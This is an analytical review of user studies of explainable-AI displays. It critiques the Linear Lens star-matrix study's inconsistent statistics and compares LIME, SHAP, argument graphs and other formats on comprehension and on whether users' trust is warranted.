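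| Trust and usability | I trust it; it was easy to understand |
| Comprehensibility | It was clear and easy to follow; it had a logical order |
| Actionability | It was useful in my context; it helped me make an informed decision |

None of these statements has a right answer. A participant who misread every star could still honestly agree that the explanation was clear. The last two statements are also hard to interpret, because Danish and colleagues don't report the participants' occupations or describe any decision they had to make. Of the participants, 88% had at least a bachelor's degree, and all said they could read English.

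The same people rated all three phases of the method. The first phase explains single neurons, the second summarises a layer in the symbolic matrix, and the third traces a forecast through the network, also using stars. The study had no comparison group, although the paper's conclusion calls it a "controlled user study".

### Seven rows that can't be right

Danish and colleagues report that comprehensibility improved with each phase. The medians are consistent with this, rising from 3.91 to 4.18 to 4.40. But the printed means fall from 4.88 to 4.15 to 3.37, which would suggest that people found each phase harder to follow than the last.

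At least some of these figures must be wrong, because a mean $\bar{x}$ and a median $m$ can never be more than one standard deviation $s$ apart:

$$|\bar{x}-m| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i-m| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i-\bar{x}| \;\le\; s$$

The first step holds because positive and negative differences can cancel out in a mean. The second holds because no value has a smaller average distance from the data than the median. The third holds because the standard deviation squares the distances, which gives the large ones more weight.

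Seven of the table's 18 rows break this rule:

| Score | Phase | Printed mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean with a different first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load | 1 | 3.41 | 2.38 | 0.81 | 2.41 |
| Extraneous load | 2 | 4.12 | 2.09 | 0.77 | 2.12 |
| Extraneous load | 3 | 3.96 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 1.96 |
| Trust and usability | 2 | 3.10 | 4.13 | 0.63 | 4.10 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 | 4.88 | 3.91 | 0.70 | 3.88 |
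| Comprehensibility | 3 | 3.37 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 4.37 |
| Actionability | 1 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 0.72 | 3.61 |

For six of the seven, the problem is visible without the standard deviation. In the third phase, for example, the lowest comprehensibility score is 3.12 and the median is 4.40. Half the scores are therefore at least 4.40 and the rest at least 3.12, so the mean must be at least 3.76, but the printed mean is 3.37.

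A wrong first digit in seven of the means is the simplest explanation and probably the right one, though only the researchers could confirm it. The last column shows that changing this digit brings each of the seven means to within 0.03 of its median. In the other 11 rows, the mean and median are never more than 0.06 apart. The changed means also fit the written description of the results, in which extraneous load falls and comprehensibility rises.

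The table also gives a median of 3.96 and a maximum of 4.99, which is odd because each kind of cognitive load has only one statement, and a single rating from 1 to 5 is normally a whole number. The scores could be averages over many explanations, but a person who always answered 4 or 5 would need at least 67 ratings to average 4.99. The participants may instead have used a slider, or the researchers may have transformed the ratings, but the paper mentions neither.

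### Consistent answers and correct answers

Danish and colleagues call the study statistically validated, meaning that they checked the questionnaire in two ways, but neither check tests what people understood.

The first check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer statements that belong together. It was 0.87 for comprehensibility and 0.81 for the three statements about cognitive load. The second value is puzzling because it implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between the three statements. People who said that the presentation made the explanation harder to understand would also have tended to say that it deepened their understanding. The researchers may have reversed the scale for one statement, but they don't say so. Some participants may also have agreed with whatever they read.

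The second check was a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the answers group together in the way the questionnaire assumes. Two of its measures of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI), are linked by

$$1-\text{TLI} = (1-\text{CFI})\,\frac{df_0}{df}$$

Here $df$ is the model's degrees of freedom and $df_0$ is the larger number for a baseline model in which the statements are unrelated. The formula applies whenever chi-squared is larger than $df$, and the paper reports a chi-squared 1.92 times as large. The TLI must then be lower than the CFI, but the paper gives 0.92 for the TLI and 0.91 for the CFI. The root mean square error of approximation should also be about 0.048 for 400 people by the standard formula, but the paper gives 0.058. The analysis may still have gone well, but readers can't rely on the published figures to show it.

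### What the ratings can still tell

The medians are probably sound, since they agree with the text and with the means that are possible values. They suggest that people found the forecast trace clearer than the explanations of single neurons. Median extraneous load, the difficulty people attributed to the presentation, was 2.38 for the single-neuron explanations and 1.94 for the trace.

The stars may have contributed to this. If participants saw the explanations as they appear in the paper, the first phase used decimal shares and the second used stars. Median comprehensibility rose by 0.27 between the two phases, but the explanations also changed from describing one neuron to describing a whole layer. Participants had also had more practice by the second phase, and Danish and colleagues don't mention varying the order of the phases.

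Tracing a forecast through three layers should be intrinsically harder than describing one neuron, yet the median rating for intrinsic load fell from 3.96 to 3.44. People may have become used to the task, or they may have found it easier to think about a forecast than about a neuron.

A reader could also rate a trace as clear without being able to answer questions about the forecast. Applied here, the three questions from the loan-model study would ask what the model forecast, which feature mattered most, and which features raised or lowered the result. The trace for Residence 2 doesn't include the forecast value. Three of its paths share the top mark of ★★★, so a reader can't tell which is strongest, and none of the paths has a sign to show whether it raised or lowered the result. The trace for Residence 1 is more useful for the second question, since only temperature has three stars, but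 six paths tie for second place.

### Six charts of the same contributions

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues used those questions to compare six ways of explaining a loan model. They recruited 438 people for this part of the study and showed each person only one kind of chart. About three quarters of the participants in the whole project knew nothing about machine learning or were beginners.

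Everyone saw the same seven scenarios, one of which compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. All the charts listed the features in the same order and showed the same contribution values, taken from SHAP. The "LIME" result below therefore applies only to LIME's style of chart, not to how LIME calculates contributions.

| Chart | What the reader sees | Average comprehension score |
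|---|---|---|
| LIME | Bars, a coloured table of features and the probability of each outcome | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | Coloured bars that lead step by step to the final probability | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | The same contributions along a single bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A table of numerical contributions with shaded rows | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A graph for each feature of how changing it would change the output | 23.9 |
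| Anchors | A rule that almost always leads to the same output, with examples | 23.0 |

The four charts that give the size and direction of each contribution did far better than the two that leave readers to infer them. ELI5, the closest to a plain table of numbers, came last of the four. But its total score doesn't directly give the model's probability, so the question about the decision may account for part of its disadvantage.

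Anchors is the most symbolic of the six, because it gives a rule in words and no number for each feature, but its low score is only weak evidence against symbols. Of LIME's 41.2 points, 27.8 came from questions about which features pushed the decision and in which direction, and an anchor doesn't give that information for every feature. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the ceteris-paribus profiles, which weren't designed to show feature importance directly. Whatever people thought of the stars, a star matrix would also do badly on this test because it has no plus or minus signs.

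A follow-up experiment supports stating contributions outright. One group saw only the ceteris-paribus graphs, while another could move the mouse over the same graphs to see the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. The second group's comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher, a fairly large gain. No group saw stars or words instead of the values, so the experiment can't show whether readers needed the exact figures.

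Participants named colour most often when asked which parts of the charts had helped. It was among the most useful features for 186 of them and among the least useful for 31. Bars were also rated useful more often than not (109 and 32), while opinion was more divided on printed values (99 and 69). Almost as many participants rated numbered axes among the least useful features as among the most useful. These answers are consistent with using a quick visual cue first and a number for detail, but they are preferences, and people aren't very good at judging their own understanding. Self-rated comprehension had a correlation of 0.33 with the scores, so it accounted for about 11% of their variation. If the same held for Linear Lens, its ratings would be a poor substitute for a test.

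### Why people who understood more trusted less

In the same study, people with higher comprehension scores tended to trust the loan model less (correlation −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute most of this to the model's bias against women, which was easier to see in the clearer charts. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, a combined loss of 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. After adjustment for perceived bias, the remaining link between comprehension and trust was close to zero.

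A correlation of this kind can't establish the cause, so the researchers also changed the model. In a test set, the original model approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. They trained a fairer version that approved more similar proportions by sex and age, and explained both versions with the same clear chart. Perceived bias was lower for the fairer model by 0.33 standard deviations and trust was higher by 0.44. (The fairer version was also a different type of model, but the participants saw only its decisions and explanations.)

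They then kept the same biased model and changed only the chart. One version was more complicated because it added ceteris-paribus graphs, and a simpler one left out the axes. People who saw the more complicated chart perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations, although their comprehension scores were almost the same.

This means that rising trust and clarity ratings for the symbolic matrix don't confirm each other, because a reader who really understood a network with a serious fault should trust it less. The effect would probably differ in size for a building's electricity forecast, where a fault is less obvious than discrimination by sex and readers have less at stake. In the loan study, trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when people expected the model to approve their own application or agreed that it should refuse them.

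### Earlier comparisons of LIME and SHAP

The difference between the LIME and SHAP charts in that study was small, and earlier experiments with the original methods also suggest a small difference. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with technical backgrounds, 24 using LIME and 22 using SHAP. A neural network sorted Boston housing data into low, medium and high prices. After studying three explained cases, participants answered questions about two new ones. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong one lost a point, and "I do not know" scored zero.

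SHAP users averaged 13.73 points and LIME users 11.42. The difference wasn't significant ($p = 0.12$), so the researchers conclude that the methods are equally comprehensible. That conclusion is too strong for such a small study. The test result implies a gap of about 0.46 standard deviations, which could matter in practice if real.

In the trial run for this experiment, people who saw labels such as "crime rate" tended to describe what they already believed about crime and house prices instead of what the explanation showed, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. The same problem could arise in any display with named columns. An energy engineer, for example, could read a star under "temperature" as confirmation that hot weather raises consumption, although the star doesn't show the direction of the effect.

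SHAP and LIME had problems similar to those of the matrix. SHAP's chart adjusted its scale to each case, so it drew long bars even when every contribution was small, and several participants mistook them for strong influences. Similarly, a neuron in the matrix can get three stars even if it barely responds to anything. LIME sorted feature values into ranges, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36. This gave readers a threshold, and LIME users did better than SHAP users on a question that depended on F1 alone. But the ranges changed from one case to another within the same price class, which confused many LIME users. Categories seem to help when readers can rely on fixed boundaries.

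Jalali and colleagues also found that confidence could be misleading. Fifteen of the 20 people they asked said the second new case was easier than the first, often because they had got used to the charts. None of the 15 answered the questions about the second case correctly. The Linear Lens participants may also have gained confidence from practice, but they weren't given a test that would show whether it was justified.

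Explanations of the network's mistakes helped participants more than either type of chart did. On their first attempt, four LIME users and seven SHAP users correctly predicted how the network would classify cases it got wrong. After seeing explanations of other misclassified cases and of cases near the boundary between classes, 15 LIME users and 12 SHAP users did. Both attempts used the same test cases, so practice may account for some of the gain.

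A forecasting study is closer to the energy networks but relied on self-reports. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people monthly sales forecasts for a consultancy. A third saw LIME charts, a third saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw only the inputs and the forecast. Each person considered ten forecasts and answered a yes-or-no question about understanding.

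| Display | "Yes" answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 86 |
| SHAP | 82 |
| No explanation | 7 |

The explanations were clearly better than no explanation, although people shown LIME or SHAP still answered "no" more than half the time. The groups answered slightly different questions, because people with a chart said whether it had helped, while the others said whether they had understood the forecast. In one published example, SHAP gave all five leading features a positive effect, while LIME gave two of its five a negative effect. People who found either chart helpful could therefore have understood the same forecast differently, and their yes-or-no answers wouldn't show the difference.

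### Labels and numbers in health decisions

Researchers in medicine have tested labels and numbers more directly, because patients often receive figures that mean little to them. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, gives the example of a 9% risk. A patient may understand the percentage but not know whether it is high, and people tend not to use numbers that mean nothing to them.

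Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008), in *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, described four studies of whether a scale from good to bad could help people use numbers in their judgements. The article that followed, *Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009), reports that it did. When the experimenters added boundary lines and evaluative labels to graphs of healthcare quality figures, people used the figures more in their judgements. Those who were less comfortable with numbers also relied less on an irrelevant mood.

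This is good evidence for labelled numbers, but it doesn't show that labels alone would work as well. The equivalent test for the symbolic matrix would compare "0.34" with "★★ 0.34" and show the cut-offs.

The labels in the health experiments also differ from the stars in what they can describe. *“R” you getting this?*, an article about infection statistics, points out that a label can describe either the size of a risk ("low") or its meaning for the reader ("good"). The stars describe only size. A neuron with ★★★ for temperature isn't better than one with a circle, but readers may assume that it is, because they know stars from reviews. National Cancer Institute slides on risk communication (2020) list film star ratings among the ways to give numbers meaning. Readers with statistical training may also associate three stars with a very small p-value, which three asterisks usually indicate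 in a results table.

*Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared labels with numerical ranges for describing uncertain outcomes. The ranges worked better when people had to answer a question about a specific possible outcome. The labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might have missed in a more complex display, but some participants then gave it too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values. A row with a single ★★★ could similarly lead an engineer to notice the main feature immediately but neglect the rest of the neuron's input.

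There are more studies of food labels, but they are less relevant. Factual labels state the amounts of sugar and fat, while evaluative labels rate the product with stars or traffic-light colours. In *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior*, most of the nine studies of numerical labels found that they had little influence on young adults' choices. One found a large positive effect, and another found that numerical labels worked about as well as the alternatives. *Which Front-of-Package Nutrition Label Is Better?* reports that researchers comparing factual with evaluative labels have not reached a consensus. These studies mostly measure what people buy. A shopper can follow a star rating without knowing anything about the food, so better choices wouldn't prove better understanding.

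### Words beside attributions

Recent research on AI explanations has studied words more than marks. *ContextualSHAP* describes an earlier comparison of three displays: the result alone, the result with a LIME or SHAP chart, and the chart with a summary written by ChatGPT. People strongly preferred the chart with the summary. As in the health experiments, the words were added to the numbers, and the preference was self-reported.

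Some readers prefer words alone. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered explanations of automated decisions under European data-protection law. Several found the SHAP plots confusing, and one suggested that plain text would suit an average consumer better. Another said the plots made the model understandable, while two thought they could mislead. The experts gave opinions about what would help but didn't take a comprehension test.

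*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tested how much the wording of an explanation matters, but used a language model as the judge. Its method groups patterns in a medical model's activations into named concepts. Another language model turned these concepts and ordinary attributions into text, and the judge chose the better explanation for each of 50 patient records. Most of the method's advantage over the raw attributions came from the concepts' names and descriptions. When the researchers removed these but kept the concepts' variables, times and weights, the method no longer clearly won.

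If people respond in the same way, the column headings may help readers understand the symbolic matrix more than the stars do. Decimals under the headings "temperature" and "hour" might be nearly as easy to read as the symbolic matrix, while stars under F1 to F5 might be as hard to understand as a table of weights.

*CoAX* (2026) also used a substitute for human readers, simulated users designed to reason about explanations as people do. The simulated users judged a model's behaviour better with feature attributions than with feature importance alone, and this held for several ways of calculating the attributions. Stars are more like importance than attribution, because importance ranks the features but needn't show which way each one pushed the output. The simulation suggests that this could be a disadvantage, though real readers might reason differently.

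Results from human readers are mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some explanations helped people predict a model's output, while others made no difference or were even associated with worse predictions. In its own experiment, people saw explanations of varying correctness and then predicted the output for new time series, a task called forward simulation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) collected comprehension scores and ratings of ease from 316 people. A study of the symbolic matrix that recorded both would show how far the matrix's clarity ratings reflect understanding.

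### Which format suits which task

None of these experiments showed the same influence shares to one group as stars and to another as decimals, so the table combines their results with reasoning about what each format can convey.

| Task | Likely better format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dominant feature of one neuron | Marks, unless several features share the top mark | The answer needs only a rough ranking |
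| Say how large an influence is, or compare two similar ones | Numbers | Dieckmann and colleagues found ranges better for specific questions |
| Tell whether a feature raised or lowered an output | Either, with a sign or colour | Kaufman and colleagues found that explicit effects improved comprehension |
| Judge whether an unfamiliar value is high | Numbers with labels and boundaries | *Bringing meaning to numbers* found that people used labelled figures more |
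| Predict the output for a new case | Numbers with stable ranges and examples of errors | Jalali and colleagues found that such examples improved predictions |
| Scan hundreds of neurons for a pattern | Marks or shading | A reader can't compare thousands of decimals by eye |

These experiments provide no evidence about the last row, which is the main purpose of the symbolic matrix. The loan and housing models had five features each, so a participant could read every number. Stars might well work better than numbers for a layer of 512 neurons, but so might the shaded table described earlier.

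On the smaller displays that a building operator might use, labels would need a reference point. The operator can learn little from a temperature contribution of +22 kWh unless she knows what is usual. "+22 kWh, high for July" would be more useful if "high" had a fixed definition, such as the top tenth of contributions from previous Julys. A similar reference point would help an engineer interpret an influence share of 0.34. With five features, an even split would give each one 0.20, so a line at that value would show which features have more than an equal share.

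## Which do people trust more, and is the trust deserved?

Nobody appears to have compared trust in a star matrix with trust in a SHAP or LIME chart. In the closest experiment, people said they trusted a graph of a network's inner workings more than a SHAP chart, but not clearly more than a LIME chart. Trust in a display is deserved if the display leads people to rely on the model more when the model is right and less when it is wrong, but most of the studies below didn't measure that.

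### An argument graph beside LIME and SHAP

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) presents a network's prediction as the outcome of a debate. The network in its user study sorts news articles into four topics using 20 filters, each of which responds to phrases of two to four words. For a given article, the method uses LRP-0 to calculate how much each filter raised or lowered the predicted topic's score, and how much each word raised or lowered each filter's activation. It turns positive values into links of support and negative values into links of attack.

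They chose LRP-0 partly because the strengths then add up:

$$\text{strength of an item} = \text{total strength of its supporters} - \text{total strength of its attackers}$$

A topic with supporters of strength 5 and 3 and an attacker of strength 2 would have a strength of 6. The graph for one article had 73 items, so the display keeps only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most, with a green arrow for support or a red one for attack. Stronger filters get larger clouds, and clicking a cloud highlights the words in the article that affected it.

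The graph and the symbolic matrix both display numerical attributions, the graph with colours and sizes and the matrix with stars. Unlike the matrix, the graph explains one prediction, shows the direction of every influence and connects each filter to the output. It also gives example phrases for each filter.

Albini and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fewer than 12% said they had expertise in machine learning. Participants saw an article, the predicted topic and the network's confidence, followed by three explanations: a plain chart of the topic probabilities, an argument graph, and a LIME or SHAP chart in its usual format. They rated whether each explanation was easy to understand, gave insight into the network and inspired trust, answering "No" (scored as 0), "Somewhat" (5) or "Yes" (10).

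The argument graph scored higher for insight than both LIME ($p < 0.004$) and SHAP ($p < 0.006$). It also scored higher than SHAP for trust ($p < 0.002$), but its lead over LIME on trust could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.32$).

The researchers report no direct test between LIME and SHAP, so the results don't show that people trust LIME more. They suggest that the result for LIME reflects the participants' lack of expertise, but that wouldn't explain why similarly inexperienced people did see a difference between the graph and SHAP. The p-values are also approximate, because the researchers used a test for independent groups even though the same people rated both the graph and the method it was compared with. A paired test could have given higher or lower values.

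Unlike the Linear Lens study, this one also included questions with right answers. In over 97% of cases, participants who saw only a filter's word cloud picked a topic that the filter strongly supported. In a harder task, they chose which of four phrases matched a filter's pattern and were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When shown only the strongest supporter and attacker, they named the network's topic in over 80% of cases. So the graph was understandable as well as trusted. But LIME and SHAP users didn't take equivalent tests, so it is unclear whether the extra trust came with extra understanding.

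The experiment used only articles for which the network was more than 95% confident. Albini and colleagues explain that if the explanation of a less certain prediction looked implausible, they couldn't tell whether the network or the explanation was at fault. This is a sensible way to test explanations, but it excludes the cases where trust is most likely to be misplaced. The network was right about 90% of all test articles, and probably more of those it was confident about, so a participant who trusted every prediction would rarely have been wrong.

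The graph differs from a SHAP chart in both what it measures and its format, and another experiment suggests that the format may matter more. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. Members of the public and medical students reported trusting Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. When the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. They concluded that a preference for text probably explained the overall result.

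### Trust in unlabelled numbers

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to numbers they can't interpret. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. The robots made identical moves, including the ones that led to failure, and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only stated each move, such as "I will move right", and one showed only numbers.

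The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible move would bring. The program that controlled the robots always chose the move with the highest value. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which move each one belonged to.

The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. They ranked the three robots on five qualities and explained their rankings. The table compares only the robot that displayed numbers with the one that displayed plain statements.

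| Quality | Preferred by AI students | Preferred by people without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the robot can do its task | Neither ($p = 0.87$) | Statements ($p = 0.014$) |
| Understandability | Statements ($p = 0.002$) | Statements ($p < 0.001$) |
| Intelligence | Numbers ($p = 0.011$) | Neither |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Neither ($p = 0.90$) | Statements ($p = 0.003$) |
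| Friendliness | Statements ($p < 0.001$) | Statements ($p < 0.001$) |

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers", and the written answers support this conclusion. Several students assumed that numbers indicated a logical method and expected to use them for debugging, even though they couldn't yet make sense of them. Some people without an AI background thought that anything so hard to understand must be intelligent. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

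The rankings support only the narrower conclusion that the numbers made the robot seem clever, at least to the students, without making people expect it to succeed. Confidence in the robot is the closest of the five qualities to trust, and neither group had significantly more confidence in the numbers than in the plain statements. SHAP values also come with feature names and often units, so readers can check them against what they know, which these participants couldn't do with the numbers they saw.

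Both groups had more confidence in the robot that displayed reasons than in the one that displayed numbers. Across all five qualities, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as great for reasons as for plain statements, and 2.66 times as great for plain statements as for numbers. Yet the numbers were Q-values, which came directly from the calculation that chose each move, while a separate language model wrote the reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud. People therefore put the most trust in the explanation least connected to the robot's decisions. All three robots performed identically, so their performance couldn't justify any difference in confidence.

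Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, use the same experiment to illustrate unintended harm from explanations. They distinguish such pitfalls from dark patterns, which are designed to deceive, but warn that a pitfall can become a dark pattern. A company that knew numbers impressed its customers could display invented ones. It could do the same with stars, particularly if it never published the cut-offs.

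### What clinicians say and what they do

Doctors have tested numerical explanations more often than energy engineers have, and their stated trust can be high. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP values for heartbeats with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction, but only nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The researchers describe the survey as formative, not a clinical validation.

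*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Centor score, a standard rule for judging whether a sore throat is likely to be a strep infection. With some types of explanation, clinicians said they trusted the AI's advice less than the Centor score, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI. The researchers think clinicians trusted the Centor score more because it was familiar and endorsed by medical organisations. If so, the ratings reflected the rule's reputation as well as the quality of the explanations. The AI support improved accuracy, so judging the tools by stated trust alone would have favoured the less useful one.

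People's ratings of an explanation may also fail to predict how closely they follow the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* asked doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On average, doctors in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely the doctors followed the AI's suggestions.

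Doctors might trust a SHAP chart partly because it matches their clinical experience. Many of the heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* supported SHAP for this reason. One said she too would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation usually cleared up such confusion. Looking for agreement with experience is reasonable, but someone who values an explanation mainly for confirming what they already believe won't learn much from it about the model's mistakes.

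None of these studies tested stars, and most of the evidence comes from small groups or from opinions given after the event. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, for example, compared SHAP with two other methods of explaining predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, but it included only ten clinicians.

### When more trust leads to worse decisions

Suppose a building operator uses a model's forecast to decide each day whether to prepare for a peak in demand. The model is right on 80 days out of 100. When she rejects its forecast, she uses her own estimate, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the model is right.

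With a plain display, she accepts 70% of the correct forecasts (56) and 50% of the wrong ones (10), and rejects the other 34. Her own estimate is right on an average of 23.8 of those 34 days, so she makes the right decision on 79.8 days in total.

A more persuasive display might raise her acceptance of both correct and wrong forecasts by 20 percentage points, whereas a more informative one might raise her acceptance of correct forecasts by the same amount but lower her acceptance of wrong ones. The table also includes results for a model that is right on only 60 days.

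| Display | Correct forecasts accepted | Wrong forecasts accepted | Right decisions, model right on 80 days | Right decisions, model right on 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 50% | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| More persuasive | 90% | 70% | 81.8 | 66.6 |
| More informative | 90% | 30% | 87.4 | 77.8 |

With the better model, the persuasive display leads to two more right decisions, but with the worse model it leads to two fewer. If acceptance rises by an amount $\Delta$ for correct and wrong forecasts alike, the change in accuracy is

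$$\Delta\,(a-h)$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ is the operator's. Each additional forecast she accepts replaces one of her own estimates, so she gains only if the model is more accurate than she is. The display doesn't help her to recognise a bad forecast. She would do about as well if someone simply told her to trust the model more.

Even with the better model, she now acts on 14 wrong forecasts instead of 10. This could outweigh the two extra right decisions if missing a peak is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

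A researcher who measured only acceptance would choose the wrong display. With the better model, the operator accepts 86 forecasts from the persuasive display and 78 from the informative one, but makes 5.6 more right decisions with the informative one. Stated trust has the same weakness as a measure. In the loan study described earlier, people who understood the biased model better tended to trust it less, which was a good result.

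To find out whether people's trust in a display is deserved, researchers need to include wrong predictions and count how often people accept them. They also need to know how well people do without the model. Neither the Linear Lens ratings nor the argument graph ratings provide these figures.

### Does leaving the model alone earn trust?

Danish and colleagues expect users to trust Linear Lens more than methods that intervene, because it only observes the model. This assumes that users know how the method produced the explanation, understand the difference between observing and intervening, and care about that difference more than about whether the explanation is clear or sounds plausible. An interpretability researcher might meet all these conditions, but a building operator who sees a bar chart probably doesn't know whether software altered the inputs to make it.

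Danish and colleagues also cite a survey in which 43% of US adults expected AI to harm them, 24% expected it to benefit them and 33% were unsure. They attribute the uncertainty largely to the fact that neural networks are black boxes. But someone could understand how a system works and still worry that it will take their job or that others will misuse it. The figures don't show that explanations would change these views, let alone that the choice between observation and intervention would.

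The experiments described above give the claim little support. LRP-0 leaves the inputs and the network unchanged, while LIME and SHAP alter the inputs. If this difference increased trust, the argument graph should have had a clear advantage over both, but it had one only over SHAP. The robot study is stronger evidence against the claim. People had the least confidence in numbers read directly from the decision process and more in reasons written by a second model. However, participants in the robot study didn't know how the explanations were produced, and the numbers had no labels, so neither result rules out an effect on people who do know.

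Danish and colleagues list the ability to enhance trust among their contributions, but their study had no comparison group, so it can't show an enhancement. A fair test would be easy to design for first-layer neurons, because observation and intervention give the same numbers there. For the neuron in the earlier warm-hour example, the product for temperature was 1.20. Setting temperature to zero and running the calculation again would lower the pre-activation by exactly 1.20. Researchers could therefore show everyone the same chart and randomly give each person one of two true descriptions:

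- "We multiplied each input by its weight in the unchanged network."
- "We set each input to zero in turn and recorded how much the neuron's total changed."

Any difference in average trust beyond chance would come from the description. With 200 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. That is about 0.18 points on the five-point scale, based on the spread of trust ratings for the symbolic matrix in the Linear Lens study. A smaller difference would hardly matter in practice.

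The experiment should also test whether any extra trust is deserved. In the earlier network with two neurons whose temperature effects cancel, temperature gets three stars in both rows but has no effect on the forecast. Researchers could show people these rows and ask whether a warmer day would change the forecast. If those who read that the network was unchanged were more likely to say yes, the description would have made them more confident in a mistake.

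### Stars that should raise doubts

The best argument for using the symbolic matrix as a basis for trust is that it can give experts a reason not to trust the model. For example, an engineer who saw the circles for day of the week in the medical clinic's rows could investigate before the first bad forecast. SHAP charts might reveal the same fault, but only if she looked at forecasts for both open and closed days.

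She learns more from such a mismatch than from a row that looks right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of sound networks and 70% of faulty ones show the pattern an engineer expects. If she starts out thinking a network is equally likely to be sound or faulty, seeing the expected pattern should raise her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to 56%, while seeing something else should lower it to 25%. An expert who treats familiar stars as strong confirmation, as some of the clinicians seem to have treated familiar SHAP rankings, will trust too many faulty networks.

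A person reading an explanation has to judge correctly which patterns are strange, since a neuron that responds to the day of the month could reflect a real monthly delivery.

The main danger of the stars is that a tidy row can make a model look reliable when it isn't. For example, the row for House 1's neuron 17 is clear, but it doesn't show that this type of network made poor forecasts for that house.

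Replacing the stars with decimals wouldn't solve the problem. Readers can't learn any more about the forecast error from a share of 0.92 than from ★★★, and some participants in the robot study took numbers as a sign of precision.

The model's record on similar days is a better guide to how far to trust a forecast than either symbols or feature attributions. An operator could be told, for example, "On the 20 most similar days, the forecast missed by 30% on average." There is some evidence that people respond to this kind of information. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* cites a small study of radiologists whose trust in a program for classifying breast lesions depended mainly on how certain its predictions were. The operator's figure would have to come from past errors rather than the network's own confidence, since a network can be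 confident and wrong.

Ehsan and Riedl recommend designing explanations that make people stop and think instead of accepting what they see, for example by asking what would happen if something were different. An energy display could prompt the operator to predict whether tomorrow's forecast would rise or fall if the day were five degrees cooler, then run the network to show the answer. If the forecast moved in a direction that made no sense for the building, she would have good reason to distrust it, however clear its stars or SHAP values looked.
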